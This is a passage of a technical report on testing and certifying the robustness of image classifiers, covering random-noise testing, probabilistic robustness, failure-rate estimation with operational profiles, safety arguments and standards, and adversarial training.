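These are percentages of images, and the share of wrong answers around each image is even smaller. When the random changes were ten times as long as the attack, 4.15% of them altered the label of one cat picture, and 0.2% altered the label of one aeroplane picture. A tester who tried a few hundred random changes on the aeroplane picture could easily have found no errors.

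Sutton and colleagues explain the gap by the number of input values. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an image, and someone draws random points from the Euclidean ball of radius δ around it. They prove that the probability of drawing a point beyond the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of input values. For n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 random changes should alter the label of at most one image in 5,000. In the experiment they altered the label of 41% of the attackable images. The theorem therefore accounts for the direction of the result but not for its size.

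A likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction for each image, so the length of its perturbation is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 0.63 times that length, a flat boundary would produce the 41%. Curvature in the boundary could also contribute.

The explanation also requires a margin, a gap between the data and the boundary that doesn't shrink as n grows. Sutton and colleagues show this with two half-balls of radius 1, one for each class, whose flat faces meet at the boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all points of a half-ball lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of its flat face. A random change of length 1 typically moves a point towards or away from the boundary by a similar distance, so about one in four such changes alters the label, however large n is. If a fixed distance separates the half-balls, this share falls towards zero as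 n grows, although an attacker still needs only a short step. A margin is desirable in itself, but it also makes the remaining weakness hard to find with random noise.

They conclude that methods that use random noise to detect or defend against attacks, including randomised smoothing, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is right for a tester searching for an adversarial example of the original network by random sampling. It doesn't undermine the smoothing certificate, which covers the majority vote and doesn't depend on finding a wrong answer.

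### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the argument in the opposite direction. Image networks make some errors in random noise, and Ford and colleagues asked how close the nearest error should then be. If the boundary is flat and the network gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

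distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. So a network that gets only one in a hundred noisy copies wrong should have an adversarial example very close to the original.

They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and they searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction. Of these networks, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit the formula least well, and its errors were further away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network didn't fit the formula at all, because its training had made it more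 robust to small changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

The formula can also fail for a single image. The model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack that aimed for this label found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could aim for any label found one with a different label at 0.024, about ten times closer than the formula predicted from the poodle errors.

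If the account is broadly right, adversarial examples are somewhat less mysterious, but a large critical radius requires an extremely low error rate in noise. Moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 1 would require reducing the error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 from 1% to below 10^−23. Testing with random noise could not show whether a network had reached that rate.

### What the isoperimetric theorem covers

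Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require the assumption of a flat boundary. Let E be the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong. If adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to any image x gives a point in E with probability μ, below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy of x to the nearest point of E is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). This bound holds for an error set of any shape, and the median distance equals it when the boundary is flat.

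The theorem therefore guarantees that, for any network, at least half of the noisy copies of x lie within the stated distance of an error. It does not limit how far x itself, the input that engineers tested, can be from the nearest error. Suppose a network is right at every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong at every point further away. With σ = 0.1, the noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the image, with slight variation, so about 1% of them fall beyond 5.71 and are wrong. Half of all the noisy copies lie within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original image is 5.71 from the nearest one.

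Real networks differ from this, and the claim that the original image is also close to an error depends on the experiments. Those experiments and the formula also do not cover tiny, isolated pockets of wrong answers. *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that if a continuous network scores the wrong class clearly highest at an adversarial example, it also gets a whole region around that example wrong. But the region may be so small that noise almost never reaches it.

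### Allowing a small share of wrong answers

Probabilistic robustness replaces the demand for no wrong answers with a limit on their share. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it at an input x as

PR(x, r) = P(f(x′) = f(x))

where someone draws x′ at random from the ball of radius r around x, according to a stated distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for this property, require the correct label y in place of f(x), the same distinction as in the first section between an unchanged label and a right one. An engineer then chooses a tolerance ρ, such as one in 1,000, and accepts the input if the share of wrong answers is no larger. With a tolerance of zero, the requirement is essentially the ordinary one, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out.

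The simplest way to estimate the share of wrong answers in the ball is to draw random points from it and count the errors. If about 3,000 points all get the right label, the share is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The number of points needed doesn't depend on the number of input values or the size of the network, so the method works on networks that no verification program can handle. Huang and colleagues turn this method into a yes-or-no test and let the user limit the probability of wrongly accepting a ball. They also prove that answering the question exactly is at least as hard as ordinary verification, which is NP-complete.

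When the share of wrong answers is very small, counting them takes a very large number of random samples. According to Zhao, the first estimator for this property that treats the network as a black box used adaptive multi-level splitting, a standard technique for rare events. It relies on a score for how close the network is to choosing a wrong class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines this as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so an attack succeeds when the difference reaches zero. The program draws random points, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, generates new random points that score at least as high, and repeats. If it takes twelve such rounds to reach zero, the estimated share of wrong answers is 0.1^12, or one in a trillion. This estimate is not a proof, because the program could miss a separate pocket of errors that none of its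 points led towards.

The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues use the volume of the ball when inputs are real numbers. In 3,072 dimensions, only about one part in 10^141 of a ball's volume lies within nine tenths of its radius, so almost all uniformly drawn points lie near the edge. A good result at radius r therefore reflects the network's behaviour at distance r rather than at smaller distances. If disturbances in use vary in size, the sampled disturbances have to vary in size too.

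Even if the definition permits only one wrong answer in a trillion, an adversary can exploit it by following the gradient. Zhao accepts this and links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, where keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. This division is reasonable if each input in use gets a fresh random disturbance, but less safe if the disturbance is fixed. For example, a scratch on a lens adds a similar pattern to every image, and if that pattern pushes images towards a decision boundary, the errors recur for as long as the scratch remains.

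### Changes that nobody chose

An engineer who knows what noise to expect can run a simpler test than estimating a share for each image. The engineer adds one random draw of the noise to each of 10,000 random test images and counts the errors. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this error rate as it does to the error rate on unaltered images. Zhao calls the corresponding average of probabilistic robustness over inputs "total statistical robustness".

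In use, however, input changes are seldom pure noise, and some cause errors far more often than noise does. Ford and colleagues tested two versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, one with ordinary training and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They used ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives each version's accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over the five levels.

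| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |

These results are from 2019 and the network is older, but they show that the share of wrong answers depends heavily on the kind of change. The ordinary network got nearly three quarters of the images with glass blur wrong, so a correct answer on a clean photograph was poor evidence that it would get the blurred version right. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more accurate on images with that noise, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast.

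Saving the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, as the public version of ImageNet-C does, cut the noise-trained network's accuracy at the highest level of Gaussian noise from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. On average over all levels, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, while the ordinary network lost less than four points. The noise-trained network had apparently adapted to the exact noise in its training data. A measured error rate is therefore good evidence only for the distribution that the testers sampled, and even saving the images as JPEGs can change that distribution.

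Ford and colleagues also cite work by Azulay and Weiss on networks that are not robust to random image shifts. Shifts and rotations have only a few parameters, so testers can search them much more thoroughly than pixel changes. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustness testing of AI systems* for two networks that recognise German traffic signs, with clean accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. They counted a correctly classified image as robust to a kind of change if their tests found no wrong answer for any permitted amount of it.

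For both networks, at least 93.9% of the images were robust to Gaussian noise, rotation, and changes in brightness and hue. Under L-infinity pixel changes, about half were robust for the less accurate network and virtually none for the more accurate one. If we judged the more accurate network, at 99.0%, only by its distance to the nearest wrong answer, we would discount almost all its test results, although most of them still apply when nobody attacks it and the signs are merely rotated or badly lit. Both networks had trained on rotated and recoloured signs, which partly explains this robustness.

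Tests with simple changes can still overstate robustness. Berghoff and colleagues found 94.7% of images robust to shifts and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% when both could occur together. The networks were also much less robust when some parts of a sign could turn brighter and others darker, as happens in patchy sunlight, and they did very badly when a sticker could appear on the sign. More recent networks are similarly vulnerable to the geometric masks used in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*.

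Goldman and Tsotsos mention a drop in accuracy on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Neither the critical radius nor the share of wrong answers around the old photographs could have predicted this drop, because the new photographs aren't altered versions of the old ones. A new photograph of a dog, for example, is usually far from every old one in pixel distance.

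## Can robustness checks be combined into a failure rate for a deployed system?

Robustness checks can in principle be combined into a failure rate if we also know how often each kind of input occurs in use, which software engineers call the operational profile. The share of wrong answers around one test image isn't a failure rate, because the system may receive similar images every minute or once in ten years. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines robustness checks with the operational profile to estimate how likely a classifier is to get its next input wrong. The calculation is a simple weighted average, but for images the numbers that go into it are very uncertain.

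### Weighting each cell by its frequency

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the set of possible inputs into cells, small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate how often an input in use falls into each cell.
3. Estimate the share of wrong answers in each cell by running the network on random points from it.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

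Here is the calculation for a system with three cells.

| Cell | Frequency in use | Share of wrong answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.0227 |

The network gets about 2.3% of its inputs wrong. Cell C receives 10% of the inputs but produces 88% of the errors. A plain average of the three cells' error rates would be 7.0%, about three times the actual rate, because it treats the cells as equally common. The failure rate also depends heavily on where the system operates. If cell C's share of inputs rises to 20% and cell A's falls to 60%, the same network gets 4.26% of its inputs wrong.

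Both columns are estimates, so the total needs a margin of error. For two independent estimates with means a and b and variances V(a) and V(b), the variance of their product is a²V(b) + b²V(a) + V(a)V(b). Suppose that only cell C is uncertain, and that its frequency and its error share each have a standard error of 0.02:

- contribution of the frequency: 0.2² × 0.02² = 0.000016
- contribution of the error share: 0.1² × 0.02² = 0.000004
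- standard error of the total: about 0.0045
- upper limit at 97.5% confidence: 0.0227 + 1.96 × 0.0045 = 0.0315

Studying how often cell C occurs would help more in this case than running more robustness checks inside it. Zhao and colleagues add up the variances of all the cells in this way, which requires the estimates to be independent. They concede that independence is hard to justify. For example, the frequencies have to sum to 1, so an overestimate in one cell forces an underestimate somewhere else.

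The method estimates the frequencies with kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded input with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. This needs no labels, so engineers can use raw recordings from earlier products. Estimating the error shares does require labels. A cell that contains labelled data takes the label of those data. If the data in a cell have two different labels, the method cautiously counts every answer in that cell as wrong. An empty cell takes whichever label the network gives most often to random points in it.

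### Results on points in a square

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, including a dataset from a challenge posed by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The closest two points with different labels in that dataset are 0.004013 apart, so the team divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The table also includes results for two image collections.

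| Dataset | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the Siemens data, the weighted average is higher than the unweighted one because many points lie near the border between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. The operational profile should provide this correction.

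The comparison with the test error is less reassuring. The cell method requires a random sample of the inputs the network receives in use. If the test points are also such a sample, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and the method's estimate should roughly agree with it. For the sparse artificial points, the method's estimate is only about a tenth of the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the high robustness of networks for such simple data, but robustness can't make a network more accurate than a representative test shows it to be.

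The likely cause is the treatment of empty cells. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the majority vote makes that label the "true" one, and the cell counts as free of errors. Zhao and colleagues assume the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which they call a strong assumption. The gap is smallest for the dense data, as expected if empty cells are the cause.

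The published margins of error are too small to explain the gap. For the Siemens data, the upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The published limits fit the paper's formula only if the figures it lists as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the Siemens limit should be 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

Cell size is another weak point because nobody knows the true distance between the classes, so the method uses the smallest distance in the data collected so far. That distance can only shrink as more data arrive. Zhao and colleagues propose monitoring it and dividing the space again when it changes significantly, which would mean repeating the robustness checks.

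### Applying the method to images

Images have far too many cells to check. With 250 divisions per value, even eight input values give about 1.5 × 10^19 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They then divided this compressed space into cells and checked only the most frequent ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, checking these cells one after another takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

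They suggest checking enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of use, and either counting the rest as entirely wrong or giving them an average error share. Counting them as entirely wrong is the cautious choice, and it adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. If they are given an average, the estimate depends on rare inputs being no worse than common ones, and rare inputs are often what safety engineers worry about most.

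For images, the estimates are higher than the test error. The CIFAR-10 network gets 8.5% of the test photographs wrong, but the cell method estimates a failure rate of 23.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poor robustness. Poor robustness does raise the estimate, but it doesn't follow that the network will fail on 23.4% of its inputs in use. They assume that all inputs in a small region are equally likely, so their program tests each image with random noise on every pixel. The 23.4% estimate therefore applies to a camera that adds such noise to every picture. If photographs in use don't have this noise, 8.5% is the better estimate.

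*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* extends the method by checking a random selection of balls instead of the most frequent cells. Each ball surrounds an image from the compressed dataset, and the paper weights each result by the estimated frequency of that kind of image. The radii are large, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, because the paper sets them just below half the separation between the classes. A radius of 0.1 allows each colour value to change by about 25 brightness levels.

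The weighting in this version looks mistaken. If the dataset represents use, common kinds of image already appear more often in a random selection from it, so weighting them by frequency counts the operational profile twice. In the three-cell example, the selection would contain the cells in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying by the same numbers again gives weights of 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which lowers the estimate from 0.0227 to 0.0054. For MNIST, the paper reports a weighted estimate much lower than the plain average and concludes that the operational profile is very uneven, but double counting would also lower the weighted estimate.

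The paper also applies the method to two vehicles with object detectors. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects six kinds of object, such as pipes and oil barrels. Each image has 196,608 values, which the autoencoder compresses to 8. The second is a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. In both studies the estimates settle as the number of checked balls grows, so the method can run on a realistic system. The studies don't show that the estimates are right, which would require comparing them with failures counted in actual use.

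### From tested inputs to untested ones

Even a rigorous robustness check covers only the ball around the tested input. The cell method covers the whole space, but this is possible only for very simple data. The other way is to estimate robustness from a random sample, as is done for accuracy. The earlier calculation for 10,000 certified inputs does this, but it requires the tester to choose a radius in advance and every sampled input to pass at that radius. Measured radii vary so much between inputs that all of them are likely to pass only if the radius is tiny.

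Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, avoided this problem by using the network's confidence. They expected confidently classified inputs to have larger radii, so a single limit for all inputs would be needlessly low for those inputs. For each input in a random sample, their program records the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input with a different answer.

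Suppose a sample contains four inputs:

| Confidence | Distance to the nearest different answer |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 |

For a new input with confidence 0.85, we take the smallest distance among all sampled inputs with at least that confidence, which is 0.008. For a new input with confidence 0.50, the result is 0.004. This method comes with a guarantee if the sample is large enough, but four inputs are too few to be useful.

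To see how many are enough, call an input a counterexample for a radius ρ and a confidence κ if its confidence is at least κ and its distance is below ρ. On a graph of distance against confidence, the counterexamples for any such pair fill a corner region. Blohm and colleagues want a sample that has at least one point in every corner region with a probability of ε or more. If a region then contains no sampled point, its probability must be below ε. A sample with this property is called an ε-net, and a known theorem gives the number of random inputs s that produces one with probability at least 1 − δ:

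s ≥ (2 ÷ (ε × ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d × ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)))

Here d measures how complicated the regions are, and it equals 2 for corner regions. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network, because only the two recorded numbers matter.

We also want to know how common counterexamples are among the confident inputs, rather than among all inputs. If at least a share p of all inputs reaches confidence κ, then fewer than ε/p of the inputs that reach it are counterexamples. We also have to establish from the sample that p is large enough, so the method gives no bound for confidence levels that too few inputs reach. Blohm and colleagues used two settings, both with an overall δ of 0.01, split equally between the two steps.

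| | Distances from an attack | Distances from a proof program |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Smallest share p | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sample size | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Guaranteed limit on counterexamples, ε/p | 1% | 5% |
| Trials consistent with the guarantee | 133 of 150 | 78 of 80 |

If the tester fixed one radius and one confidence level in advance, about 46,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough for the first setting. The sample of 989,534 is over 20 times as large because the guarantee covers every radius and every permitted confidence level at once.

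The trials used 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 9.5 million parameters, far more than earlier methods for certifying global robustness could handle. After computing the limits, Blohm and colleagues checked them on 10,000 separate test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of the 230 trials, and in the other 19 the limits still followed the general pattern of the test data. Trials in the slowest group took about five hours each.

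These results are encouraging, but an attack can miss the nearest wrong answer. The guarantee in the left column of the table therefore covers only the wrong answers that this attack will find on future inputs. The proof program can't make this error, but it gives the weaker limit of 5%.

A more serious problem is that the inputs in the sample are not independent draws from the world. Blohm and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for the sample, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 photographs. They added random noise to these to produce 989,534 inputs, so each photograph appears about a hundred times. If each photograph is counted only once, the sample is about a hundred times too small for the guarantee.

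They also prove what happens when the sampled inputs differ from those in use. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the two, the limit becomes (ε + Λ) ÷ (p − Λ). In the first setting:

- with Λ = 0: 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 1%
- with Λ = 0.001: 0.0011 ÷ 0.009 = 12%
- with Λ = 0.005: 0.0051 ÷ 0.005 = 102%, which is no limit at all

A program can usually distinguish noisy photographs from clean ones, so Λ is probably close to 1 in these experiments. If so, the theorem gives no guarantee about clean photographs, and the agreement with the test images is an experimental finding.

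The guarantee also concerns whether answers stay the same, not whether they are correct, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Engineers would still need to test accuracy on representative inputs. A 1% limit on the share of insufficiently robust inputs is also far above the failure rates that safety standards allow for critical components.

### Where the evidence goes in a safety argument

Engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation of Neural Networks*, propose a template for the part that deals with the network. One of its goals is that the probability of a systematic fault in the network is low. Three separate goals support it:

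- The network performs safely on a representative test set.
- The network uses the correct concepts and relations, such as recognising digits in order to read speed signs.
- The network is robust against all relevant perturbations.

The test set and robustness are parallel goals here. But in their survey from the same year, the same two engineers argue that test data lose their significance if the network lacks robustness. If so, a failure on robustness would also undermine the evidence for the test-set goal.

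The parallel layout is defensible for inputs that resemble the test data but misleading for altered ones, because an assessor could read a good test result as evidence of how the system handles dirty lenses and ageing sensors. Dividing the claim by kind of input would be clearer, with test results alone supporting the part about unaltered inputs, and test results together with certificates supporting the part about altered ones.

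*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* includes a calculated accident probability in its safety argument for the underwater vehicle. Engineers first list what can go wrong at each connection between components. For example, the object detector could send a wrong value to the part that avoids obstacles, which can lead to a collision with the equipment under inspection. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, and calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the individual failures. In a hypothetical case, the vehicle comes too close only if the classifier is wrong and a separate sonar alarm also fails. If the probabilities are 0.0227 and 0.001 and the failures are independent, the accident has a probability of 0.0000227.

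Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable accident rate to find out how reliable the classifier must be. The paper proposes the record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but notes that statistics on their performance may be lacking.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists fourteen properties of neural networks and their development that can lead to dangerous behaviour. One is brittleness, which it defines as large changes in the output after input changes that leave the meaning the same. Brittleness covers the effects of weather, lighting, sensor noise and deliberate attacks. It also covers flicker in video, when a detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next although the scene has hardly changed. Poor coverage of the operating environment and differences between development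 data and the data met in use are separate items on the list.

Abrecht and colleagues use brittleness to trace the causes of failures, without attaching a probability to it. For example, a car might fail to stop because someone put a sticker on a stop sign and the car's brittle network missed the sign. Once engineers know the cause, they can work out which countermeasure to consider, such as a second type of sensor. This seems more realistic than calculating a single failure rate for a system as complicated as a car in a city, but it doesn't establish how much brittleness is acceptable.

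In an aviation research project led by Airbus, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculated a failure rate for obstacle detection in freight trains that run with no staff on board. They were interested in the same function for aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically, but did not yet have enough specifications and data for aircraft. Like the cell method, their method in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* divides the possible images into classes and uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining probability of error. But it derives the classes from the network's layers instead of from pixel distances, so that the tests cover the network's internal structure.

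The target in the study by Peleska and colleagues is less than one hazard in ten million hours. If the system processed ten images per second and every obstacle missed in a single image were a hazard, the permitted error rate would be about 3 in a trillion images, which is too low to demonstrate by testing a single network. They rely on redundancy instead. Their design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the train goes into a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They conclude that such a design could meet the target with cameras alone, at speeds of up to 120 kilometres per hour.

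This conclusion depends on the channels failing independently. If each of three channels misses an obstacle with probability 0.01, the probability that all three miss it is one in a million. But if one in a hundred of each channel's misses has a cause that affects all three, the probability is at least one in 10,000. Common causes are plausible for neural networks, since Szegedy and colleagues found that separately trained networks get many of the same altered images wrong. Adding radar or infrared sensors, which Peleska and colleagues also consider, should reduce shared failures more than adding cameras would.

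### What standards and law require

International standards describe how to assess robustness, but they don't set a required level of it. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness properties. ISO has also started work on a third part about statistical methods. Developers still have to choose the metric, radius and acceptable failure rate themselves.

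In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later review. Manufacturers following it should derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that its data are suitable, and support the result with an assurance argument. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. Monitoring matters for any failure rate calculated with an operational profile, because the rate is out of date as soon as the profile changes.

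Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail, and the article names adversarial examples among these. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

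These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Cars, trains and aircraft fall under separate EU laws, so Article 15 will not bind their makers directly. The AI Act requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws.

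## Does adding adversarial examples to the training data make test results mean more?

Adding adversarial examples to the training data can make test results mean more, but mainly for the kind and size of change that those examples contain. Engineers do this in two ways. In counterexample-guided augmentation, a method Schwalbe and Schels name in their survey, they collect images that a trained network gets wrong, add them to the training set and train the network again. In adversarial training, a program alters images to fool the network at every training step, and the network learns from the altered images. Only adversarial training is meant to make the network give the right answer throughout a ball.

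### Collecting failures and training again

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried the method on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around the cars in a road scene. They wrote an image generator that pastes up to three cars onto a photograph of a road. Fourteen numbers control the background, the cars and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. Since the generator places the cars, it knows the correct boxes and nobody has to label anything. One cycle runs as follows:

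1. Choose the fourteen numbers and render the picture.
2. Run the detector and compare its boxes with the correct ones.
3. If the detector fails, save the picture and its settings.
4. When there are enough failures, add half of them to the training set, keep the other half for testing, and retrain.

The detector fails on a picture if its precision or recall is below 75%. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds.

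After training on 1,500 generated pictures, the detector had an average precision of 98.5% on 750 others. A random search through 10,000 settings still found 103 failures. Dreossi and colleagues then ran three cycles. The table shows the average precision of the best network from each cycle, on the original test pictures and on the failures kept for testing.

| Network | Original test pictures | Failures of the original network | Failures after cycle 1 | Failures after cycle 2 |
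|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After cycle 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After cycle 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After cycle 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each cycle fixed many of the known failures, but the next search found new ones in the retrained network. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance, which is reasonable because the search picked settings at random. If every search collected the same number of failures, the failure rate fell to roughly a quarter between the first search and the third.

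The gains on the failure sets are harder to interpret. Those pictures are in the test because one network got them wrong, so a different network would probably do better on them even without new training data. Comparing two retrained networks avoids this problem. Adding 750 counterexamples from a random search raised average precision on the failure sets by 14.4 percentage points, while ordinary augmentation with cropped, mirrored and blurred copies raised it by 4.9. But Dreossi and colleagues did not try adding 750 ordinary pictures from the generator, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing failures and how much from more varied pictures.

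The saved settings can also show what kinds of scene the detector fails on. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with a white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. Searching only among settings like those of earlier failures found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, about three times as many as the random search. Adding 250 of these pictures improved the detector about as much as adding 750 found without such guidance. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, includes this kind of augmentation.

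All this evidence concerns pictures from the generator. A lower failure rate on them supports a claim about real roads only if the generated scenes are realistic enough, a question Dreossi and colleagues left for later work. The method also doesn't search the ball of small pixel changes around any picture, so a detector that has learned to handle many car positions may still fail when someone slightly alters the pixels.

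### Attacking the network while it learns

Adversarial training changes what the training algorithm minimises. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training examples small. Madry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the radius ]

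The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. One training step for photographs at a radius of 8/255 runs in this order:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack the current network on each image, with seven steps of projected gradient descent of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
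5. Discard the altered images and attack the adjusted network on the next batch.

For a linear classifier, we can compute the inner maximum exactly. The classifier in the first section has a score of 1 at its image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 30.72. The lowest score within 8/255 is therefore 1 − 30.72 × 0.0314 = 0.036. With the usual loss for two classes, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.31 in ordinary training and 0.68 in adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore has more loss to reduce by raising the score or shrinking the weights, even though the classifier already gets the original image right.

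For a deep network, the attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. Danskin proved that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true worst point can also be used to lower the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly, because ReLU neurons aren't smooth and the attack may miss the worst point. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

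Goodfellow and colleagues used an earlier version in 2014, with a one-step attack and an equal mix of original and altered images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.25, the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. They explain that random changes have an average effect of zero on the score, so most noisy images are no harder for the network than the originals.

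One-step attacks take little compute, but training on them can fail suddenly, as Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) show in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. In one of their runs at a radius of 16/255, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 weight updates. At the same time, there was a sharp rise in the number of training images on which the one-step attack lowered the loss instead of raising it. They argue that training on such images distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. A developer who evaluated the network only with the attack used in training could miss the collapse.

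### What adversarial training has achieved

If a network classifies a test image correctly and stays correct under attack, it probably gives the same answer throughout the ball around that image. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct test answers that stay correct under attack. The table lists this share for several networks at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
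|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 2017 | 95.2% | 3.5% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 77% |
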